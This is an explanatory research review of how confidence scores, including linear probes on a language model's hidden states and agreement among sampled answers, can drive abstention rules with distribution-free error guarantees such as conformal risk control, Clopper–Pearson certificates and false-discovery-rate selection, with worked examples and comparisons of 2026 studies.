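# Can probes on a language model's internal states support guaranteed abstention?

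## Probes, abstention rules and what a guarantee promises

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question instead of risking a wrong answer. Current models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark of factual questions to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a right one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

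The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that always gives a full answer therefore scores 100%, however accurate it is. The share of wrong answers among the answers a model gives is usually much lower. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Its wrong answers are 11% of the remaining 42%, or a little under 5% of all questions, so roughly 7% of its answers are wrong, ignoring partial ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the net score of 48 (correct minus incorrect, in percentage points) and the hallucination rate of 50% together imply that about one in five of its answers is wrong.

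Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames benchmarks that reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, so that attempting every question is the best policy. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, make the same criticism and add that training a model to abstain when it lacks an answer can make it refuse indiscriminately. They instead leave the model unchanged and add a rule that computes a confidence score for each answer, returns the answer if the score is high enough, and otherwise declines. The score can come from the model's output or its internal states, and under certain conditions the rule can have a proven upper limit on its error rate.

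### Scores from inside the model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers in a model with seven billion parameters. The vector passes through about 30 layers in a model of that size. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to the vector. A second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then adds the result of a computation on that token alone. Researchers generally think much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the MLPs. The vectors after each layer are called activations, or hidden states. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final layer's hidden state.

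A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector and estimates whether the model's answer is right. To train one, a researcher puts some hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers to the model, stores the vector at a chosen layer and token each time, and marks each answer right or wrong. Logistic regression then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

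comes out near 1 when the stored vector h belongs to a right answer and near 0 when it belongs to a wrong one. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit from chasing accidents of the sample. The language model itself does not change, and once the probe exists, scoring an answer takes one weighted sum.

Probes can read a model's internal states at different points in the text. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, read the state at the last token of the prompt, so their score exists before the model writes anything. An early version of their software kept recording after the model had begun to write, which let the answer leak into a signal meant to precede it. They found the bug and now test for it. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, scores worked solutions to mathematics problems after they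 are written. That probe averages mid-depth vectors over the reasoning steps and appends the vector at the final answer.

Researchers also choose what the probe learns to predict. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree, which is related to correctness but distinct from it. They also tested a classifier that sees only which words occur in the question, a control that more studies should run. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the probe failed to beat this classifier at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. A probe can do well simply because some kinds of question are harder than others and the wording reveals the kind. Such a signal may still be good enough for abstention, but there is less reason to expect it to keep working when the subject changes.

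All this requires access to the activations, which only the developers have for the commercial models in the opening paragraph. Ghosh and colleagues used open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Balaji used models with 0.8 to 8 billion. It is mostly unknown whether probes on the largest current models would behave the same way.

### Scores from the output

The alternatives to probes need no access to the model's internals, although some need token probabilities, which not every provider reveals. The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Xu and colleagues use perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 0.36 to the power −1/3, or about 1.41. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain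 of every token, and higher values mean more uncertainty.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris") and measuring the spread over the groups. If seven of ten answers share one meaning, two share another and one stands alone, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), about 0.80. If all ten share one meaning, the entropy is zero, which indicates no uncertainty even if the model has made the same mistake every time. The method also requires ten generations instead of one.

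One can also ask the model how sure it is, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues requested confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers lost points. The three measures barely correlated with one another (between −0.07 and 0.25). In the numerical version, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, but in over a quarter of those cases the same model passed on the question when wrong answers lost points.

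A score is useful for abstention to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration, which means that answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time, is a separate property and not much help here. Ghosh and colleagues had stated confidence, agreement among samples and a probe's score for 842 questions. Stated confidence, after adjustment, had the smallest calibration error because it stayed close to the average accuracy, but it separated right answers from wrong ones worst. Agreement among samples separated them best, and the probe came in between, though the comparison is not quite fair because the probe was trained to predict disagreement.

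### The threshold

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong when it answers all of them, a base error of 20%. With an abstention rule set at a certain threshold, it answers 500 and gets 40 of those wrong. Coverage, the share of questions answered, is 50%. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 40/500, or 8%. Joint risk, the share of all questions answered wrongly, is 40/1,000, or 4%. Joint risk always equals coverage times selective risk.

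A lower threshold means more answers and, usually, a higher share of errors. Tracing selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. For the model in the example it might run like this:

| Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 10 | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| 500 | 40 | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| 750 | 100 | 75% | 13.3% | 10% |
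| 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A perfect score would keep the selective risk at zero up to 80% coverage, while an uninformative one would leave it near 20% at every level of coverage. With any score, a rule that cuts the wrong answers from 200 to 40 has to withhold at least 160 answers.

Lowering the threshold affects the two kinds of risk differently, which matters for the proofs. Joint risk never falls, because each additional answer is either correct or another error. Selective risk can rise or fall. For example, if one of the three most confident answers is wrong, selective risk is 33% after those three and drops as correct answers are added.

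The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject inputs is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. He also derived the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule assumes that these probabilities are known. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener instead treated the task as a problem of learning from a finite sample, under the name selective classification, and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage.

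### Four promises

A guarantee about future questions requires more than a curve measured on past ones. It needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that weren't used to train the probe, and an assumption that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. The resulting bounds require no other assumptions about the data, including its subject or the shape of its distribution, so statisticians call them distribution-free. There are at least four kinds of these bounds, which are easily confused in papers and product descriptions.

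The best-known bound concerns sets of answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed and set out at book length in 2005, gives for each question a set that contains a right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. This report calls that probability set coverage, to keep it apart from the share of questions answered. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs one number from the calibration set. Take nine multiple-choice questions, and for each compute a misfit score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Sorted, the scores are

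0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.91.

For α = 20%, the threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 9, that is rank 8, so the threshold is 0.62. The set for a new question contains every option with a misfit of at most 0.62, or a probability of at least 0.38. If the model gives A 0.52, B 0.40, C 0.06 and D 0.02, the set is {A, B}.

The guarantee holds because the correct option of the new question also has a misfit score, which brings the total to ten with the nine old ones. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks (ties aside), so it is among the lowest eight with probability 80%. With α = 5%, the recipe would use the tenth-lowest of the nine old scores, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every option to keep the guarantee.

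Set coverage is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers a rule would give. Suppose the rule answers only when the set has a single member, and does so for 500 of 1,000 questions. With 80% set coverage, 200 of the 1,000 sets can miss the right answer, and if all of those are single-member sets, 40% of the answers given are wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a further difficulty with open-ended questions. A right answer can be phrased in countless ways, so there is no obvious misfit score for "the" right answer. They apply the same quantile method to the model's uncertainty about its own answer. This guarantees how often the model answers, but a further argument is needed to show that the answers are correct.

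A bound on joint risk limits the chance that the model both answers and is wrong. Joint risk never increases as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control can bound it directly. With 1,000 calibration questions, the method picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers let through, plus one, divided by 1,001, is at most α. For α = 4% that allows 39 wrong answers, one fewer than in the running example. The bound's weakness is that a rule can meet it by abstaining on most questions, even if most of its answers are wrong. A rule that answers 50 questions out of 1,000 and gets 40 of them wrong has a joint risk of 4%, but nobody would want to use it. Xu and colleagues object that an operator can already see how often the model answers, and so needs to know how far to trust the answers it gives. That seems right for most uses, but joint risk is still the natural quantity when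 someone has to plan for total harm over a stream of questions.

The (α, δ) bound limits selective risk itself. In Balaji's formulation, a procedure that turns a calibration set into a threshold is (α, δ)-valid if the selective risk at that threshold is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. An unlucky draw can yield a threshold that is too lax, and δ caps the probability of this. A threshold issued with this guarantee is a certificate. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure issues none and the model abstains on every input, which counts as meeting the bound.

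Suppose the running example's 1,000 questions are the calibration set, and δ is 10%. Of 500 answers above the threshold, 40 are wrong. That is an observed error rate of 8%, but the true rate could well be higher. The Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact upper confidence limit for a proportion, is about 9.8%, so the data support a certificate that the error rate is at most 10%, but not one for 8%. This calculation assumes a single threshold fixed in advance. A procedure that tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best has 20 chances to certify one wrongly. The simplest correction uses a twentieth of δ for each threshold, which raises the limit to about 11.6%. With fewer labels, the gap between the observed rate and the limit widens quickly. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv brought certificates of this type to deep neural networks in 2017, for image classifiers, and Balaji's main procedure is derived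 from theirs.

Control of the false discovery rate applies to a batch of new answers. Conformal selection, developed by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, assumes each new answer is wrong unless its score is strong enough evidence against that. In the form that Balaji tests, it compares the score with those of the wrong answers in the calibration set. If 3 of 200 wrong answers score at least as high as the new one, the new one gets a p-value of (1 + 3)/201, about 0.02. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most α·k/m, and m is the batch size. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted, at or below α. The share counts as zero if no answers are accepted.

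Since this is an average, an 8% guarantee would still hold if half the batches had no errors and the other half had 16%. The procedure is also conservative. To accept 500 of the 1,000 answers in the running example, it would need α near 40%, although only 8% of those 500 are wrong. This is because it does not account for four in five new answers being right.

None of the four bounds applies to a particular question or topic. The 500 accepted answers with 40 errors might consist of 400 on history with 10 errors and 100 on drug doses with 30. The selective risk would then be 8% overall but 30% on drug doses. An answer also counts as wrong whenever the grader marks it wrong. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people rechecked 200 automatically graded outputs and agreed with 195 of the grades. The other five were correct mathematics answers that the software had marked wrong because of their formatting.

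### A bad score still gives a valid bound

None of the proofs requires the score to be informative. The split conformal argument uses only the rank of a new score among old ones, so it holds even for random scores. If every option in the multiple-choice example received a random misfit score between 0 and 1, the threshold would be around 0.8, and the set would hold 3.2 of the four options on average and contain the right one 80% of the time, as guaranteed.

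The same is true of certificates. Balaji's proof relies on the fact that, once the threshold is given, the calibration answers above it are a fair sample of the answers the rule would accept in future. The number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true selective risk, whether the score comes from a probe, perplexity or a coin flip. The procedure is therefore valid even with a random score, which in the running example leaves about 20% of accepted answers wrong at any threshold. With a target of 10%, the model practically never gets a certificate and stays silent, while with a target of 25% it can answer everything.

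The guarantee is valid for any score fixed in advance, and a better score increases coverage, the share of questions answered. A guarantee is therefore no evidence that the probe inside an abstention method works. The evidence is the coverage the probe achieves at a target error rate well below the base error rate, compared with the coverage a simpler signal achieves at the same target.

The probe's training data must be kept out of the calibration set because the guarantee requires the score to be fixed in advance. With unrestricted weights, a linear probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers can fit any labelling of 300 questions perfectly, even a random one. Calibrating on those same 300 questions would then find no errors above the threshold, so the procedure would certify a very low risk. The probe can still make errors on new questions, because it has never seen their labels. Their scores are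 therefore not exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the proof fails at its first step. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Balaji splits the problems 30/40/30 into sets for training, calibration and testing, and freezes the probe before looking at any calibration label. Each run uses one solution per problem, because several solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together and would make the sample look larger than it is. Every other choice that depends on labels, such as which layer to read, also has to be made before looking at the calibration labels. Trying 30 layers on the calibration set and keeping the best one is a way of training on that set, if only slightly.

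### When exchangeability fails

Exchangeability is an assumption about deployment, and no calibration set can vouch for it. Some repairs exist for when it fails, at a cost in labels or coverage. It can fail in several ways:

- New topics: users ask about subjects missing from the calibration set, where the probe may rank answers worse or not at all.
- A changed base error: the questions get harder, and the risk rises even if the probe ranks as well as before. The rule in the example accepts 460 of 800 right answers and 40 of 200 wrong ones. At a base error of 40%, the same proportions give 345 right and 80 wrong, a selective risk of 19% in place of 8%.
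- An updated model: new weights produce different activations, so the old probe reads vectors of a kind that it never trained on, and the model's errors may have moved as well.
- Selection by score: a system that generates 32 answers and keeps the one the probe likes best will tend to pick out the wrong answers that the probe overrates, whereas the calibration set held ordinary ones.

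## Abstaining when a model's sampled answers disagree

A probe is only worth building if it does better than signals anyone can compute from a model's output. The best known of these signals is disagreement among repeated answers. A model that names the Danube nine times out of ten when asked which river flows through Vienna has probably learned the fact. If it names five different rivers, at least four of them are wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) uses this idea in an abstention rule with a proven error bound. Newer methods have changed the bound, but many still start from sampled answers.

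### Counting matches and choosing the threshold

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sample several answers to the same question and have the model itself judge how similar they are. The simplest score is the number of samples that match the answer the model would return, so if eight of ten match, the score is 8. The rule returns the answer if the score is at least some threshold λ.

The threshold comes from conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed as an extension of conformal prediction. As in the earlier example with 1,000 calibration questions, it limits the number of wrong answers let through. If W(λ) is that number for threshold λ and n calibration questions, the procedure picks the smallest λ for which

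(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the new question as one the model answers wrongly. If we knew the actual outcome for the new question, we could choose the smallest threshold λ* at which wrong answers were returned on at most a share α of all n + 1 questions. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance of returning a wrong answer to it at λ* is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict as λ* because it assumes the new answer is wrong. A stricter threshold can only remove wrong answers, so the same bound holds for the real threshold.

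That last step works for the joint risk but not for the selective risk, which a stricter threshold can raise. As Xu and colleagues point out, the bound therefore applies to the joint risk. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call this risk the hallucination rate, which readers could easily mistake for the share of wrong answers among those returned.

The two can be far apart on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of such questions wrong, the calibration set has 499 of them, and α is 5%:

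| Matches required | Answered | Wrong | (W + 1)/500 | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 40 | 12 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 9 or more | 70 | 24 | 5.0% | 34% |
| 8 or more | 110 | 44 | 9.0% | 40% |

The procedure requires nine matches. The model then answers 14% of the questions and gets a third of those wrong, which still meets the 5% guarantee because the wrong answers make up less than 5% of all questions. In general, a joint bound of α only limits the selective risk to α divided by coverage. With α at 5%, that limit is 10% if the model answers half the questions, but 100%, or no limit at all, if it answers one in twenty.

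Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule on closed-book questions, which the model must answer without looking anything up, and the hallucination rate reliably stayed within the bound. The agreement rule abstained about as often as rules based on the answer's log-probability on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, but much less often on Temporal Sequences, where responses are long. This is probably because a long response can be worded in many ways, each of them improbable even when the model assigns the content a high probability.

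Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a similarity function with a cut-off to decide which answers count as right. They also give a separate conformal method for setting the cut-off so that the matching has a known accuracy. Most later studies just use a fixed cut-off.

### Selecting answers from a batch

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead bounds the false discovery rate in a batch, which is closer to what a user wants to know. It also uses conformal selection, but the denominator of its p-value is the size of the whole calibration set plus one, while in the version Balaji tests it is the number of wrong calibration answers plus one.

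In the running example, 40 of the 200 wrong answers score above the threshold, so an answer at the threshold gets a p-value of 41/1,001 (about 0.04) instead of 41/201 (about 0.20). Accepting half of the new answers then requires a target of about 8% instead of about 40%. The smaller p-value is valid because it bounds the chance that an answer is both wrong and scores that high, which accounts for most answers being right.

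The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then decides how many answers to accept. As an example, take 99 calibration questions, five new answers and a target of 10%. For each new answer, we count the wrong calibration answers that score at least as high. If the counts are 0, 1, 6, 7 and 24, adding one to each and dividing by 100 gives p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.25. The procedure compares these in order with limits of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, which are multiples of one fifth of the target. It accepts every answer up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Here that is the fourth, so it accepts four answers, even though the third p-value is above its limit. If the fourth p-value were 0.09, it would accept only two. Whether a question gets an answer can therefore depend on which other questions arrived with it. This is fine for a stack of X-ray reports that can be processed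 together, but awkward for a chatbot that has to answer each question as it arrives.

Gui and colleagues train a small classifier to produce the scores, much as one would train a probe, but all its inputs come from the model's output. They sample 19 extra answers per question, for 20 in total. The inputs include the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, the word overlap among the answers, the number of distinct meanings, semantic entropy, and several measures computed on a network that links the answers by similarity. The proof would still hold if activations were added. When they used one input at a time, network measures based on word overlap did best, and the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true was among the worst.

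With an error target of 5% on TriviaQA, the method accepted half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, or a little under 40% of all questions. That model got about a quarter of the questions wrong. The method accepted almost no answers from OPT-13B, an older model that got half of the questions wrong. Gui and colleagues also tried using the model's own probability estimates, so that a 5% target meant accepting answers with an estimated chance of at least 95% of being true. The error rate then exceeded the targets, and fewer right answers were accepted than with the conformal method. The conformal method worked well with a few hundred labelled questions.

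The same method was applied to chest X-ray reports, where a report counts as right if at least 12 of 14 findings match the radiologist's. An accepted report can therefore have two wrong findings without counting as an error.

### Bounding selective risk directly

Several methods from 2026 aim to control selective risk for single questions. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why conformal risk control can't be applied directly to selective risk. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected number of wrong answers returned, minus α times the expected number of all answers returned, is zero or less. Each wrong answer adds 1 − α to this total and each right answer subtracts α. With α at 20%, one wrong answer cancels out four right ones. The total can therefore rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so the argument that a stricter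 threshold can only help no longer applies.

LEC (linear expectation constraints), a method from earlier in 2026, chose the loosest threshold at which this total was low enough on the calibration set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, later showed that LEC has no general guarantee. Its counterexample is a population of questions with four levels of confidence, on which LEC has an exact error rate of 20.8% with 25 calibration questions and a target of 20%. A search over all thresholds tends to stop at one that did well on the calibration sample by chance.

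Lin and Dong deal with this by also requiring the total to be low enough at every stricter threshold. This removes isolated thresholds that pass by luck, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In return, the share of questions the model answers is 6 to 7 percentage points higher than with a finite-sample bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a simple and rather loose confidence limit.

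Wang and colleagues keep a finite-sample guarantee by certifying one safe threshold on a first set of labels, then using a second set to loosen it by a limited number of steps. The guarantee holds on average over draws of the second set, so the particular threshold in use may exceed the target. It's hard to see a practical case for this method yet. Learn then Test, an older method that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, gives a high-probability guarantee for the chosen threshold itself, and it kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons.

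Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compute semantic entropy from ten samples and put a Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate at each threshold. They divide the permitted failure probability δ by the number of thresholds in their theorem but not in their experiments. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their printed algorithm goes through all the thresholds, even after a failure, and keeps the loosest that passes, so neither their theorem nor fixed-sequence testing covers it.

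The measured error rates nevertheless stayed below target in almost every case. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a target of 5%. Only 14 of 100 random splits of the data produced a threshold, and the error rate in those averaged 5.5%. When so few splits produce a threshold, the ones that do are disproportionately those whose calibration samples happen to understate the error rate.

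Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to competition mathematics with a method they call PriceCheck. A model solves each problem again from scratch, and each new solution counts as a vote for or against the proposed answer. The researchers fix 23 voting rules in advance and test each one, correcting for the number of rules. A typical rule returns the answer if three votes agree with it before three disagree.

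The table gives the coverage that these methods reached. Ranges are across models, and the figures for Dong and Shinnou use the Clopper–Pearson limit.

| Study | Signal | Questions | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Dong | Semantic and word-sequence entropy | CoQA (conversation) | 15% | 46% |
| Lin and Dong | Probabilities of the options | MedMCQA (medical exams) | 15% | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | Entropy over the options | CommonsenseQA | 20% | 61–78% |
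| Wang and colleagues | Token probabilities | TriviaQA | 20% | 0.4–39% |
| Dong and Shinnou | Semantic entropy | CommonsenseQA | 10% | 13–87% |
| Dong and Shinnou | Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 10% | 52–99.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | Votes from new solutions | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 76% |

The last column shouldn't be used to rank the signals, because the base error rates and targets differ. The mathematics answers had a base error of only 4.3%, so a 1.5% target required removing about two thirds of the errors. On TriviaQA, none of Dong and Shinnou's seven models was wrong more than 17% of the time, so with a 20% target they all answered every question. With a 5% target, coverage fell to between 24% and 72% for six models, and the seventh got a threshold in only one of 100 splits.

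The two TriviaQA rows are also hard to reconcile. Dong and Shinnou report a base error of 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues ran LEC on the same model with a target error rate of 20%, and it kept only 35% of the answers. Since LEC accepts as many answers as the calibration data seem to allow, the model's base error in that experiment must have been above 20%, and probably well above. Prompts may explain part of the gap, but grading is a likely cause, since Dong and Shinnou count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. An answer with the wrong name could pass if the rest of the sentence is similar, and a certified 10% error rate means little if the grading misses errors.

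Ranking quality doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' poor results on TriviaQA either, since AUROCs were roughly 0.79 to 0.85 on both TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. The datasets differed in the margin between the error rate at the safe threshold and the target, weighted by how many answers passed the threshold. A small margin left little room to loosen the threshold, however well the score ranked the answers.

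### The running cost of sampling

Sampling takes little compute when answers are short. Generating ten answers of a few words each adds modestly to the compute needed to process a long prompt once, but comparing the answers adds more. Gui and colleagues sample 20 answers, which gives 190 pairs to compare, and they use a second language model for part of the comparison.

Sampling takes much more compute when solutions are long. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, each new solution from a model with 8 billion parameters took 5,384 tokens on average, so the 16 they drew per problem took about 86,000. A rule that stops at three votes either way needs three to five solutions, or roughly 16,000 to 27,000 tokens, even for questions it declines. Running a check that takes little compute first, and voting only on the undecided cases, can reduce this to less than a third, with similar coverage.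 *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) takes a related approach to language models that grade other models' work. The system sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which raises coverage while a Clopper–Pearson guarantee still holds for the two modes together.

Generating extra solutions helps separate right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and colleagues' data, a new solution agreed with 80% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones, although further votes help less than these rates suggest if the model keeps repeating the same mistake. The model's own probability that its answer was correct requires no new text, but at its best cut-off it passed 73% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. It never produced a certificate at any target from 0.5% to 2%. A probe takes about as little compute as that confidence score, so on long problems it could be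 useful even if it ranked answers somewhat worse than the votes do.

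## How much a model must abstain whatever the signal

A model that is often wrong has to decline some minimum share of questions to meet an error target, however well a score ranks its answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives this minimum and tests how often a certificate can be obtained in practice. The experiments cover eight datasets and six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks are extracting names from text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice exam questions and filling in JSON records (a common format for structured data). Of the six scores tested, two use token probabilities and four compare ten sampled answers. Kotte tested no probes, but the minimum applies to them too, because its derivation doesn't involve a score.

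### The minimum abstention rate

Let μ be the base error, α the target for selective risk and c the coverage. The base error is an average over the answers the rule returns and the answers it withholds:

μ = c · (error rate among returned answers) + (1 − c) · (error rate among withheld answers).

This is the law of total expectation. If the rule meets its target, the first error rate is at most α. The second can't exceed 1. So μ ≤ cα + (1 − c), which rearranges to c ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α). The share of questions the model declines is therefore at least

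(μ − α) / (1 − α).

Qwen2.5-72B has a base error of 24% on CoNLL, a set of news texts in which the model has to find names. With a target error of 10%, the minimum abstention rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 outputs are each either right or wrong. With a score that separated them perfectly, the system could return all 760 right outputs and 84 wrong ones before the error rate passed 10%. It would have to abstain on the other 156.

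NQ Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google, is much harder. The same model gets 70% of them wrong, so it has to decline at least 66.7%. Qwen2.5-3B gets 84% wrong and has to decline 82.2%, so it would answer fewer than one question in five even with a probe that identified every error.

The idea behind this limit on coverage is older than Kotte's paper. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) describes the risk–coverage curve of a perfect score, which stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − μ. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the accuracy of a perfect score beyond that point as (1 − μ)/c. Setting this accuracy equal to 1 − α gives the same limit.

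The minimum depends on which risk the user wants to bound. For joint risk it is μ − α, slightly lower at 14% in the CoNLL example, because the rule only has to remove enough wrong answers, however many right ones remain. If the user wants to bound selective risk separately for each topic, the minimum can rise. Suppose half the questions have a base error of 4% and the other half 44%. The overall error is still 24%, but the rule must now abstain on at least 37.8% of the hard half, or 18.9% of all questions. In practice, such guarantees can require far more abstention. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for groups of science exam questions, and coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold.

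There are two ways around the limit, and neither involves a better score. First, a certificate is allowed to fail with probability δ, and when it does, the rule may abstain too little. Second, changing the answers, for example by using a stronger model or giving the model documents to consult, lowers μ. The limit depends on μ in deployment, so when a threshold is carried over to harder questions, a minimum can apply that didn't exist during calibration.

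### Why rules abstain more than the minimum

Kotte splits the abstention that a given score requires into three parts. The first is the minimum described above. The second, dispersion, depends on how the losses are spread, and is always zero for questions graded right or wrong. It matters when outputs can be partly right, as in name extraction, where the loss is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of true names found. Suppose the average loss is 50% and the target is 25%. If half the outputs are perfect and half are complete failures, the model has to withhold a third of them, even with a score that ranks outputs perfectly by loss. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it has to withhold half, because removing a partly wrong output lowers the average less than removing a complete failure. The difference, one sixth, is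 the dispersion part.

The third part, ordering, is the extra abstention that arises because the score ranks some wrong answers above right ones. Only this part depends on the signal. In the running example, where the model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, it is by far the largest:

| Target selective risk | Abstention needed with this score | Minimum | Due to ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 25% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
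| 8% | 50% | 13.0% | 37.0% |
| 4% | 75% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| 3% | 90% | 17.5% | 72.5% |

The minimum abstention rate never exceeds the model's base error rate, however strict the target, but the extra abstention caused by the signal's imperfect ordering of answers can cover all the remaining questions. A better signal could therefore reduce abstention a lot for a model that is right most of the time, and the possible reduction grows as the target gets stricter.

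Some of that room for improvement is out of reach because the perfect score used for comparison is based on the grades themselves, including wrong grades and those for answers that were right by luck. Rabanser and Papernot illustrate the effect with Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The area between the model's accuracy–coverage curve and that of a perfect score was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

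Rabanser and Papernot also show that recalibrating a score does little to improve how it ranks answers. If a transformation preserves the order of the answers, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.7 and every 0.8 into 0.5, exactly the same answers are accepted at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a model's probabilities, can change the order slightly, but on Gemma it made the stated confidence more accurate and left the gap to a perfect score unchanged. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies narrowed that gap. They list classifiers trained on hidden representations to predict correctness, that is, probes, among the other methods that can reorder answers.

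### Three ways to allow for luck

The three parts describe a rule whose true error rate is known. A certificate relies instead on a confidence limit on that rate, and a loose limit makes the model abstain more. Kotte compares three such limits.

Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the number of examples but not for how much their losses vary. Kotte's version adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss of the n answers above the threshold. With 40 errors in 500 answers and δ at 10%, that adds 5.5 percentage points to the observed 8%, for a limit of 13.5%. It would add the same 5.5 points if every answer had a loss of exactly 8%, even though the average would then be much less uncertain.

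The empirical Bernstein bound, for which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived improved constants, uses the variance of the observed losses. It adds

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance. The second term is a charge for having to estimate the variance from the same data. In the example the limit is 12.4%, a modest gain. The gain is much larger when the losses are small and similar. Kotte's JSON task has 360 calibration examples per model, an average loss of 3.3% and a variance of 0.007. With those values, Hoeffding gives a limit of 9.8% and Bernstein 6.3%.

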